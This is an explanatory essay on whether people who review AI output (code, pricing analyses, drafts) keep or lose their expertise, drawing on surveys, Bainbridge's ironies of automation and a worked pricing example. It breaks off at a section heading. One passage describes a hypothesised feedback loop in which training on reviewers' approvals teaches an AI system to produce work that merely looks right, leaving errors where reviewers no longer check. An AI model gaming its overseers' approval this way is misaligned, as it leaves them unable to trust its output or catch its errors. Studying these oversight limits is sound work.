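# Does reviewing AI output maintain or erode expertise?

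## Reviewing AI output as work, and the skills it draws on

Reviewing AI output means reading, testing and correcting what an AI system has produced, and deciding whether it is good enough to use. Programmers do it with code, lawyers with drafts, and analysts with reports. Many of them used to produce the same kind of work themselves, and people disagree about what happens to their expertise once they mostly check. Some think checking keeps professionals in practice, while others think it only makes them feel in practice as they lose the ability to do the work, and perhaps the ability to judge it. Psychologists raised a version of this problem for industrial plants in the early 1980s. The answer depends a good deal on which ability is meant.

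### From producing to checking

The best figures come from software engineering. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI coding assistants, asking the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. In the second round, 82% of 101 respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, and 2% said they spent more. In the first round, 80% of 158 respondents said they spent less.

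The survey only weakly supports the idea that the saved hours went into reviewing. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "about the same", reviewing code averaged 3.03 in the first round and 3.15 in the second. Among the 88 engineers whose answers the two researchers could compare over time, no single task changed by a statistically significant amount, but the balance between tasks did, moving towards verification (reviewing, testing, debugging) and away from creation (designing, writing, restructuring code). Verification as a group still averaged slightly under 3, so the job shifted towards checking mainly because creation work shrank.

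Vella and Blincoe suspect that the old labels don't cover all the checking, since an engineer who reads a suggestion and rejects it may not think of that as "code review". They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Their data are self-reports from people who had kept using the tools, 41% of whom were in New Zealand in the first round. However, logged behaviour also suggests a shift from writing code to reviewing it. In a study of open-source projects that they cite, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

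All of this predates the wide use of coding agents, which plan a task, edit files and run the code themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company considers it conservative because its tracing has gaps. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and one would expect unusually heavy use there. Fortune (2026) gives lower figures from elsewhere: about 30% of code at Microsoft, according to its chief executive in April 2025, and about 29% of Python functions in a study of US code on GitHub.

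Anthropic says its engineers, who used to type code, now direct and review AI's work, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes, so AI now does some of the checking.

Reviewing is also only one part of supervising an agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and sorted their supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating reusable instructions. Developers who still fix things by hand get some practice writing code, while those who only read and approve get none.

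The evidence is thinner outside software. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that a "verification bottleneck" is turning knowledge workers from composers into auditors, but its case is largely theoretical. By contrast, a large field experiment cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) found that knowledge workers saved time with AI but showed no detectable change in their mix of tasks. Programmers are well into the shift from producing to checking, but it would be rash to apply their figures to every profession.

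### What a reviewer can be good at

Suppose an analyst sets prices for a chain of shops. For years she built each pricing analysis herself. She pulled the sales records, removed the weeks that would distort the results, estimated how strongly customers react to a price change, and worked out whether the change would raise profit. Now an AI system does all of that in minutes. She reads the result and approves it, corrects it or sends it back.

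Suppose a product costs the chain €6, sells for €10 and sells 1,000 units a week, for a weekly profit of €4,000. The AI evaluates a 5% price rise, to €10.50. If each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%, the shops sell 925 units and profit rises to about €4,160. If each 1% reduces sales by 3%, they sell 850 units and profit falls to €3,825. The recommendation depends on the estimate of how much sales fall when the price rises, and a reviewer can't tell from the presentation whether that estimate is right.

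The analyst's *production skill* is her ability to do this work from scratch, without AI. Her *evaluation skill* is her ability to judge whether a finished analysis is right, whoever or whatever made it. Since the AI arrived, she has also acquired a *model of the AI's errors*, a sense of where and how this particular system tends to go wrong. Suppose the system habitually leaves promotion weeks in the data. Low prices coincide with advertising in those weeks, so customers look more sensitive to price than they are, and the AI advises against price increases that would be profitable. After a few months, she checks the promotion weeks first.

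A person can have any one of these abilities without the others. A former head of pricing may see at a glance that an estimate is implausible but be unable to rebuild it, having not used the software for fifteen years. A junior may build sound analyses by one fixed procedure but miss a flaw in a colleague's work that follows a different one. A temp told to look for promotion weeks may catch most of this AI's errors while knowing almost nothing about pricing. These hypothetical cases show only that the abilities can exist separately in principle. How closely they correlate in real professionals is an empirical question.

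The difference matters most when the AI changes. A reviewer's model of the AI's errors describes roughly where the *error boundary* lies, which separates the inputs a system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. An update can suddenly move that boundary. Suppose the new version removes promotion weeks properly but treats weeks when the product sold out as weeks of weak demand. If the product tended to sell out when the price was low, the records understate demand at that price. Customers then appear less sensitive to price than they are, and the AI recommends price rises that lose money. This is a *novel failure*, an AI error of a kind that the reviewer has not met before.

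The temp checks the promotion weeks, finds nothing wrong and approves the output. The analyst will do better if her evaluation skill is intact. But we can't tell from her record up to that day whether it is, because errors caught through general judgement look the same in the log as those caught through familiarity with the system.

A reviewer can also miss an error despite having the skill to catch it. One possible cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. A reviewer with this bias might not check for the sold-out weeks, even if they were able to find them.

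### Losing a skill and never having had it

*Skill decay* is the loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice. *Deskilling* is a broader term that covers both skill decay and a lowered need for skill, when either is caused by a change in how work is done. The chain can deskill the pricing job on the day it installs the AI, because nobody needs to build an analysis any more, even though the analyst still can.

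Medical writers have discussed deskilling most, but they use the word for different stages of the process. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a definition under which clinicians are deskilled once they have fewer opportunities to use a skill. *Ontological deskilling* describes accounts in which a machine takes over a task and the unused ability then weakens. Evidence that clinicians have fewer opportunities to use a skill therefore does not show that their ability has weakened.

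Someone who joined the pricing team after the AI arrived is in a different position. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a person doesn't develop a skill because the AI does the thinking that would have built it. It also credits them with the concept of "mis-skilling", in which a person learns a distorted version of a skill from faulty AI output. A new hire who has read two hundred analyses with the promotion weeks left in, and believes this is the correct method, is mis-skilled.

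If the analyst and the new hire had to work with raw sales data without the AI, both might fail with the same score, but for different reasons. She has lost skills that a refresher might restore, whereas he never learned them and needs teaching from the beginning. Telling these cases apart requires measuring people's skills before the AI is introduced, or at least comparing them with people who never used it. The same person can even be in both positions at once. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience can still have a weak grasp of a particular kind of case.

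### Why good results with a tool are weak evidence of learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person does during practice, from learning, which is what the person retains. Bjork (1999) warned that some training conditions produce rapid improvement but poor retention, while others slow progress but improve retention, so learners' performance can mislead them about how much they have learned. In a later review, *Learning versus performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) concluded that performance during training is often an unreliable measure of learning.

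*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Those with unrestricted access to a tutor built on GPT-4 earned practice grades 48% higher than pupils without it, but scored 17% lower than them in the exam, which they took without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the lower exam scores. The pupils were learning the mathematics for the first time, so the result concerns skills that fail to form and has no direct bearing on experts who check finished work.

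The exam in that study was an *unaided test*, which measures what a person can do without the AI. People who had AI help do not always do badly on such tests. Riva and colleagues also report that an AI assistant raised the number of issues 5,172 customer-support agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and that the agents kept part of that gain when the system went down. Timing complicates the interpretation of both kinds of result, because when researchers withdraw the AI and test at once, a drop may reflect lower motivation or an abrupt change of conditions as much as missing skill.

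A reviewer needs more than one unaided test. Asking the analyst to build an analysis from raw data measures production skill. Asking her to judge finished analyses without AI measures evaluation skill, but only if the examples are well chosen. If every flawed example comes from the system she reviews each day, she can pass just by knowing the errors it tends to make. A fairer test would include mistakes made by people or by an unfamiliar system. This would test *transfer*, the effect of practicing one task on later performance of a different one.

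### Bainbridge and the plant operators

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control with some examples from flight decks. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

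Taking over manual control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. He may also be unable to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections. A plant that needs manual control usually has something wrong with it, so controlling it takes more skill than normal running does.

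She argued similarly that people retrieve knowledge they use often, and that they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice has little lasting effect. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she noted a concern that these plants depended on skills the next generation could not be expected to have. In later terms, the former manual operators face skill decay, and the next generation faces never-skilling.

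Training solved only part of the problem. Operators can use simulators to stay practised at handling known faults, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and practice in recognising familiar faults does not prepare operators for unfamiliar ones. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead. She also saw that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice on the job. She therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. By the same reasoning, an AI that errs every day gives the pricing analyst more practice than one that errs twice a year.

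Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. Her operators sat in front of panels where almost nothing happened, and she cited research showing that people cannot keep up effective visual attention in such conditions for much more than half an hour. Today's reviewers, by contrast, read a new piece of work each time. Vella and Blincoe call the supervision of coding assistants active for this reason, though they add that generated code, unlike an industrial process, has no target state to measure it against, so each output needs a fresh judgement. The analyst is therefore less likely than the operator to lose attention, but she has still stopped building analyses. How much expertise she loses depends on whether reading analyses uses the same knowledge as building them.

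## The case that reviewing erodes expertise

The pricing analyst still reads analyses every day, so it may seem odd that she could lose the ability to judge them. People who expect her to lose it reason roughly as follows:

1. To build an analysis, she has to recall methods and construct something with them. To review one, she mostly has to recognise whether something in front of her is wrong, which exercises less of what she knows.
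2. Her feedback as a reviewer comes from the AI's mistakes, so those mistakes are what she learns.
3. She then looks hardest in the places where the AI usually errs.
4. This works while the AI keeps making the same kinds of error, and the success feels like expertise.
5. To catch a novel failure, she needs the knowledge of pricing that she has stopped practising.

If this is right, the reviewer keeps catching errors until an update to the AI changes the kinds of errors it makes, and then she misses many at once with no earlier sign of trouble.

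In the modest version of the argument, a reviewer loses only her ability to build analyses, which her employer might not mind because nobody asks her to build them any more. In the stronger version, reviewing also gradually erodes her ability to evaluate them.

### Who makes the argument

A 2026 newsletter from the company TinyFish makes this case most directly. Someone who reviews AI output all day learns where the model invents facts, which prompts give unreliable results, and how to spot a confident paragraph that is subtly wrong. TinyFish accepts that this knowledge is real, and says it "feels like expertise". But a person who knows where the AI gets a pricing analysis wrong may be unable to produce one herself, and may not find out until she has to.

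TinyFish argues that some of today's reviewers have never done the work they review, whereas editors had usually written a great deal and film directors had studied their craft closely. It is responding to the objection that good editors and directors judge work they could not produce themselves.

The newsletter offers little evidence for its view. It cites a study of visual composition to support the claim that people who make creative work judge it differently from curators and critics, partly because makers stay interested in novelty. That study appears to be *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, which attributes the interest in novelty to art and design experts in general, compared with non-experts. That comparison tells us little about experts who stop producing.

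TinyFish also cites a survey in which 43% of the most advanced AI users said they deliberately do some work without AI to keep their skills sharp. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), which published the survey, gives a figure of 30% for other professionals. This shows that people worry about losing skills, but not that they lose them. TinyFish also cites a test in which expert reviewers of research averaged only 36.2% accuracy, and says nobody yet knows whether people can build good judgement by reviewing alone.

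In *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, R. L. Sutter argues that senior researchers learned to spot errors by reading junior colleagues, whose mistakes leave recognisable signs, such as a claim that doesn't quite fit the method. An AI can invent a citation with a real-sounding journal, plausible authors and a suitable date. Senior researchers read it with the same confidence they bring to a colleague's work, but that confidence comes from experience with human errors.

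More reviewing does not necessarily build expertise. Sutter argues that expertise comes from seeing consequences, and that someone who has read 500 AI-generated reports without ever learning which ones contained errors is more confident than a novice but no better at judging them.

TinyFish describes a reviewer with an accurate picture of the AI's errors, while Sutter describes one who has learned nothing reliable even about those. The difference comes from feedback. The analyst probably falls in between, because she catches some errors herself, hears about a few others when a price change goes badly, and never hears about the rest. If so, she will know the most about the errors she could already catch.

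Sutter supports the argument with cases of professionals letting AI errors through. Radiologists at every level of experience followed wrong suggestions from a mammography tool, courts sanctioned lawyers over invented citations, and 59% of 800 software professionals said they ship AI-generated code they don't fully understand. None of these cases compares the same people before and after a period of reviewing, so people may have been poor at checking machines all along. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey of 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms, in which Green concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require.

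*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), makes the academic case that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of its evidence concerns AI use in general. For example, it cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from checking a finished essay. Its evidence on experienced developers who oversee coding agents is closer to reviewing. These developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They were taking shortcuts, but the evidence doesn't show that they knew better before they began overseeing agents.

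### Why the loss could stay hidden

A small calculation shows how a reviewer could lose most of her evaluation skill without anyone noticing. The numbers are invented. Let *f* be the share of the AI's errors that are of familiar kinds, *a* the share of those familiar errors that the analyst catches, and *s* the share of the remaining errors that she catches through her knowledge of pricing. Then:

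share of errors caught = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

Suppose that 90% of the errors are familiar and the reviewer catches 95% of those. If she also catches 60% of the unfamiliar ones, she catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%, of all errors. If her knowledge fades until she catches only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, her overall rate falls to 87.5%. Then suppose an update leaves only 30% of the errors familiar.

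| | Knowledge intact (*s* = 0.6) | Knowledge faded (*s* = 0.2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update (*f* = 0.9) | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4 points |
| After the update (*f* = 0.3) | 70.5% | 42.5% | 28 points |

Her knowledge fades by the same amount in both rows, but the effect on the total is multiplied by 1 − *f*, the share of errors that are unfamiliar. Out of 200 errors before the update, she misses 17 with her knowledge intact and 25 once it has faded. A manager would struggle to notice eight extra misses, especially since nobody has recorded the errors she missed. After the update, the same fading raises her misses from 59 to 115.

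The update also lowers the total of a reviewer who has kept all her knowledge, from 91.5% to 70.5%, so a bad month after an update doesn't prove that a reviewer's expertise has eroded. To show that, one would have to compare her with a similar reviewer who had stayed in practice.

The calculation also assumes that *a* stays at 95% while *s* falls. If she needed her knowledge of pricing to catch the familiar errors too, both rates would fall together and her results would get worse long before the update, which would make the loss much easier to spot.

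A low *s* also doesn't necessarily mean that she has forgotten anything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish lost competence from automation bias and from a failure to follow the current situation. A checklist could remind her to look for sold-out weeks, but it would not restore lost knowledge.

An employer may choose to let its staff's skill fade. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. The checker's evidence and the staff's skill add together, so extra skill helps staff catch few additional errors when the checker already finds almost all of them. The organisation then saves money by cutting back on practice, even if it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error.

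In Gan and Gan's simulated example, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But staff with the strong checker then get no routine practice, and when it fails they initially detect 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in the organisation with the weak checker. These figures depend on the chosen parameters, and the model assumes, rather than tests, that skill fades without practice. It also covers a failure that everyone knows about. An analyst facing a novel failure has a harder problem because the AI still appears to be working.

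Retraining after the failure would come too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at the required level of 1 fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73 while they wait. To stay at or above 1 for all four decisions, they would have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. An employer who wants this margin has to pay for it in advance, while everything seems fine.

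### Fears among engineers who review AI code

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One employee estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Some feared losing the deeper skills needed to both write and critique code.

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it too much. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone. A security engineer described Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, the kind a talented junior might suggest, and said it took experience to see the danger.

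The interviews also suggest how producing work might teach things that reviewing it doesn't. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads documentation and code unrelated to it, and so learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses that extra reading. The pricing analyst may lose something similar. When she pulled the sales records herself, she could notice, while looking for something else, that a product had sold out.

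A senior engineer was less worried because they mainly used AI where they already knew the right answer. But they had learned to recognise it by writing software the hard way, and thought a junior engineer would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

Others rejected the concern. One said that working with AI still required careful thought and had sped up learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and a third saw no reason to think coding would ever return to how it was before AI. Several compared the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, after which most programmers no longer needed to know how a computer manages memory.

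These replies mostly answer the modest version of the argument. Losing the ability to write code by hand may matter little if nobody needs to do it again, but someone still has to judge the AI's code. The comparison with programming languages also leaves out this need. Programmers can forget about memory because they seldom need to check how the language handles it, whereas most of the engineers in the survey said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

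The survey can't settle who is right. Anthropic doesn't report how many engineers feared losing skills, and nobody tested their skills. Answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic thinks both problems may have made answers too favourable to Claude, so neither is much reason to dismiss the fears as exaggerated. The engineers were using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

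### Can someone catch an error without understanding it?

The main objection to the erosion argument is that reviewers need expertise to recognise errors. The analyst has to know how advertising affects sales to see that promotion weeks distort an estimate. If she can't recognise errors without knowledge of pricing, she exercises that knowledge every time she catches one, and keeps practising throughout a year of reviewing.

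*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a case that seems to support this. Maya, an accountant with fifteen years in the restaurant business, had three months to build a live revenue dashboard in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote code she could not have written herself. She checked the results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, and noticed, for instance, when they covered the whole fiscal year instead of the particular days she had asked for. She credited her expertise for catching such errors.

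But a reviewer can catch a familiar error just by recognizing it. The first time the analyst found promotion weeks in the data, she probably had to work out why they were a problem. By the fiftieth time, she only has to compare two lists of dates, which the temp can also do. Maya's case is also unclear, because she could compare the dashboard with trusted figures. If they didn't match, she would have known something was wrong even if she didn't understand why. The case comes from a consulting engagement led by one of the two authors, and nobody tested whether her accounting knowledge improved, held steady or declined.

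Some errors take more knowledge to catch than others. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, argues that checking AI output takes little competence when there is an easy way to do it, and a great deal when the AI's mistakes are hardest to see. Reviewers may end up doing a disproportionate share of the easy checks. Anthropic's engineers preferred to give Claude tasks whose results they could check quickly, which is sensible but gives them less practice at difficult judgements.

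The objection therefore holds for errors the analyst has to reason about, and the reply holds for errors she has seen many times. If so, the variety of the AI's errors matters more for her expertise than their number, because correcting the same mistake every day takes little thought.

To properly approve an AI analysis that has no errors, a reviewer has to consider what could be wrong and rule it out, which might exercise a good deal of knowledge. But a reviewer can also approve it because the usual mistakes are absent. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate.

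### Which premises need evidence

Few would dispute that reviewing and producing are different tasks. But the case that reviewing erodes expertise also needs evidence that knowledge used only in producing fades, and that the reviewer will later need it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* argues that people can verify work only because they once learned to compose it. Junior traders, for example, come to understand markets by building pricing models, testing assumptions and running into gaps in their knowledge. This is plausible, but it concerns how people acquire judgement, and doesn't show that someone who already has it must go on building models to retain it.

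*Ascertaining Learning* argues more cautiously that checking an AI's proof requires real mathematical knowledge. For example, a student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may struggle to check a proof that relies on it. The paper doesn't claim that students can gain this knowledge only by constructing proofs unaided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that people who hand work to an AI may keep their judgement about what is worth wanting, but predicts that their skill at evaluating output will erode without practice. Both sides could agree that this skill needs practice and still disagree about whether reviewing counts as practice.

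The claim about feedback is also empirical, and whether it holds will vary between jobs. If the chain follows the AI's advice and raises a price, the sales figures over the next few weeks show roughly how customers reacted. An analyst who compares them with the forecast learns about pricing as well as about the AI. An analyst who never sees the figures, or can't separate the effect of the new price from the effects of many other changes, learns much less.

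Reviewers adjust their attention to the author of the work. The programmer Glyph notes in *What Is Code Review For?* that reviewers might check a late-career colleague's code for habits left over from old programming languages, and an early-career colleague's code for gaps in the tests. Glyph warns that a language model doesn't fit this pattern, because it doesn't learn from repeated corrections as a colleague does. If an AI's errors are too irregular to learn, the reviewer never gets the long run of success that the erosion argument describes, and her problem is visible from the start. The argument works only if the errors are regular enough to shape her attention and she looks less carefully elsewhere. The experiments on error boundaries bear on whether people do this.

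Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives one reason to expect that success will feel like expertise. Programmers who didn't understand a piece of code used to find out when they failed to make a working change to it. Now the AI can supply a change that passes the automated tests, and a reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing they understand the code. This explains how people could misjudge themselves, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

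The claim that a reviewer needs domain knowledge when the AI fails in a new way comes closest to being true by definition, because her model of the AI's errors can't include one she has never seen. There are still exceptions, such as an automatic comparison with stock records, which could flag the sold-out weeks without the analyst's help. And once somebody discovers the new error, the analyst can check for it, so the worst of the damage happens between the update and that discovery.

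Mitchell and colleagues suggest why the discovery might take a long time. Developers often train AI systems on signals from users, including whether they approve the output. If tired or poorly informed reviewers approve work that merely looks right, training can reward that appearance, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. If it occurs, new kinds of failure will appear most often in the places reviewers no longer check.

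## The case that reviewing maintains expertise, or the part still needed

Some people think the pricing analyst's new job keeps her in practice. Others accept that she will lose the ability to build an analysis, but think the loss is acceptable because the job now requires her judgement instead.

### Checking as practice

One practitioner wrote that "reviewing AI-generated pull requests" (proposed code changes) "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs." *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark from a sample of blog posts and Reddit threads. There are three main reasons to believe it.

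A reviewer sees more cases than a producer. Suppose the analyst used to finish two analyses a week, about 100 a year, and now reads ten a day, about 2,500 a year. If one analysis in a hundred involves something odd, such as a rival shop closing halfway through the period, she used to see about one such case a year and now sees about 25.

She also has to give reasons when she sends an analysis back. She has to explain why the promotion weeks distort the estimate, not just say that it looks wrong. Someone who builds analyses can follow a sound method for years without having to defend it.

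Finally, she sees solutions she wouldn't have thought of. If she has always compared sales before and after a price change, the AI may show her how to compare shops that changed the price with shops that didn't.

People in some other professions already seem to stay expert largely by reviewing others' work. A book editor reads far more manuscripts than any novelist writes, and has to tell authors why a chapter fails. A senior doctor listens to juniors present their patients and asks what else could explain the symptoms. We think of both as experts, although other people do much of the first-hand work. In software, researchers have asked reviewers what they gain from reviewing.

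### What software teams say code review teaches

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for more work. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied the practice at Microsoft before AI wrote much code. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

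The interview guide had no questions about learning, but all but one interviewee gave it as a reason for reviewing. They said that code authors and reviewers both learned about system design, team conventions and "additional code tricks". One tester noticed during a review that a colleague had just built a feature he could use in his own work. A senior developer thought that if you learned nothing about that area of the code, the review could have been better.

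In the survey, 38% of programmers ranked sharing knowledge among their top three reasons for reviewing, and 57% ranked finding a better solution there. A reviewer who proposes a better solution has to do some of the design work herself, so this kind of reviewing is close to writing the code. Interviewees also said understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing it, which suggests they were doing more than recognising familiar mistakes.

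However, these are people's reasons for reviewing, and nobody tested what they had learned. Only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those were about simple logic errors. Some interviewees complained that reviewers commented on formatting because it was easy, while missing real mistakes. A reviewer can make many such comments without using much expertise.

The survey also offers some support for the other side. In it, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, mainly because it was deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Many of those reviewers owned the files, so their insight may have come from writing the code rather than from reviewing it. Another practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?"

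Since Microsoft's reviewers were also writing code, the study can't show whether reviewing alone would have kept them sharp.

### What changes when an AI is the author

Bird returned to the subject thirteen years later in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The team interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. They asked some of those who had worked before AI-assisted coding how review had changed.

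Half of the 322 people who answered the relevant questions agreed that code review was now less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Most (62%) said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. On whether review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the company's code, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed. One interviewee still called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

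These answers count against the idea that AI output teaches reviewers new methods, although some developers may care less about coding techniques now that they write less code. Other answers support the view that reviewing maintains expertise. Seventy-one percent said their reviewing now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. Judging whether a change should be made probably takes more expertise than spotting a badly named variable.

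Critics of the maintenance view also object to the comparison with editors because, as TinyFish points out, most editors wrote before they edited. That explains how editors acquired their judgement, but it doesn't show that they have to go on writing to keep it. An editor who still edits well twenty years after last writing a book is an encouraging precedent for the analyst, who also learned by producing, but offers little reassurance about the new hire who never built an analysis. The survey also provides little evidence about people like him, because only 8% of respondents started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived.

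The volume of AI output is another problem. If the analyst reads ten analyses in a 7.5-hour day, she has 45 minutes for each. If the AI's speed leads her employer to send her forty, she has about 11 minutes. She then sees four times as many cases but may learn less in total. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, describes reviewing colleagues' code as a bottleneck that also taught people, because it forced them to understand the code. He says senior engineers could once review code faster than juniors could write it, but a junior with an AI can now produce code faster than a senior can properly check it.

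Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that the pressure is real. In it, 47% of respondents said they now more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Agarwal and colleagues propose that shallow reviewing gives people less chance to improve, and that spending less time coding also weakens their reviewing skill. They built this theory from practitioners' opinions, using language models to sort the material, and have not tested it.

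AI output also reads fluently, and one practitioner warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Someone interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI change that fixed one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the change. But fluency can also make people more careful. A programmer in Agarwal and colleagues' sample treats AI code as the work of an overconfident junior and reads every line "like it's a puzzle". Reading code that way sounds like good practice, if one can keep it up.

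Finally, Sutter objects that reviewers may never learn which errors they missed. When the author is a colleague, the reviewer gets at least some correction from conversation, because the author can explain the choice and show that the reviewer's objection was mistaken. Questions and answers about the meaning of a change were the second most common kind of comment in Bacchelli and Bird's sample.

Developers who submit AI-written code may be unable to explain it when a reviewer asks. Newman and colleagues asked developers about this, and 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this had become rarer. One interviewee described asking an author why they hadn't done something differently, and being told that the AI had done it that way and the author had left it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI assistants for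 reviewers could make this worse, because a reviewer with a ready-made risk report and a chatbot to answer questions has less reason to inspect the code or talk to its author.

The view that reviewing maintains expertise is therefore most plausible for a reviewer who learned by doing the work herself, has enough time for each case and finds out when she was wrong. If the analyst checks forty analyses a day and never sees the sales figures, the comparison with a good editor gives little reason to think she will keep her expertise.

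### A skill that nobody needs back

Most of us are worse at mental arithmetic than a Victorian shopkeeper, and it rarely matters. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual steps. Programs called compilers now do that work, and few employers mind if a programmer can't. On the second view, the analyst's ability to build an estimate from raw sales records is also becoming unnecessary. Her job still requires her to judge which prices to question, what would count as a good answer and whether the AI has given one.

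Some developers already describe their work this way. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. One developer said, "I spend my time on architecture and judgment instead of code." Another expected that most of engineering would involve refining the criteria for success more than the things built to meet them. A third said AI wrote over 90% of the team's code while the developers acted as "a protective layer".

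But only 12.4% of the answers were mainly about new work created by AI, such as directing agents or setting standards for them, while 45% described doing familiar work faster. The question also prompted people to report gains, so someone who had gained one ability and lost another would naturally mention only the gain. Nobody tested the developers' skills, and fewer than one in ten of those invited to take part replied.

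Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish skill from judgement, which correspond closely to production skill and evaluation skill. They argue that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers must supply the judgement. A developer who takes the time to understand an AI's solution can better judge the next one. She can then write down what a good solution looks like, perhaps as an automated test, and move on to harder problems.

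Even people who welcome the new division of labour don't assume that their judgement will keep up without effort. A developer who approves more and more work without improving her judgement becomes what Choudhuri and colleagues call a "hollow orchestrator", who keeps the job but can no longer follow the work. One respondent relied on knowledge of the field to catch the AI's fabrications, and expected to miss more of them as that knowledge went out of date.

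Some people also lack the judgement to begin with. About a quarter of the answers described work beyond the person's own skill, knowledge or capacity. One developer now contributes to the visible part of websites without having had time to learn the usual tools. If he can't judge that code, it's because he never learned how, not because he lost the skill. The second view is reassuring for people who learned a job before AI took over the routine part, so it doesn't apply to him.

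Which part of a job the AI takes also matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an argument by Autor and Thompson that automation raises the expertise an occupation demands when it removes the least expert tasks, and lowers it when it removes the most expert ones. Pulling sales records was the clerical part of the analyst's job, while deciding which weeks would distort the estimate took knowledge of pricing. The comparison with mental arithmetic would be fair if the AI only pulled the records, but it also decides which weeks would distort the estimate.

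### The record of earlier tools

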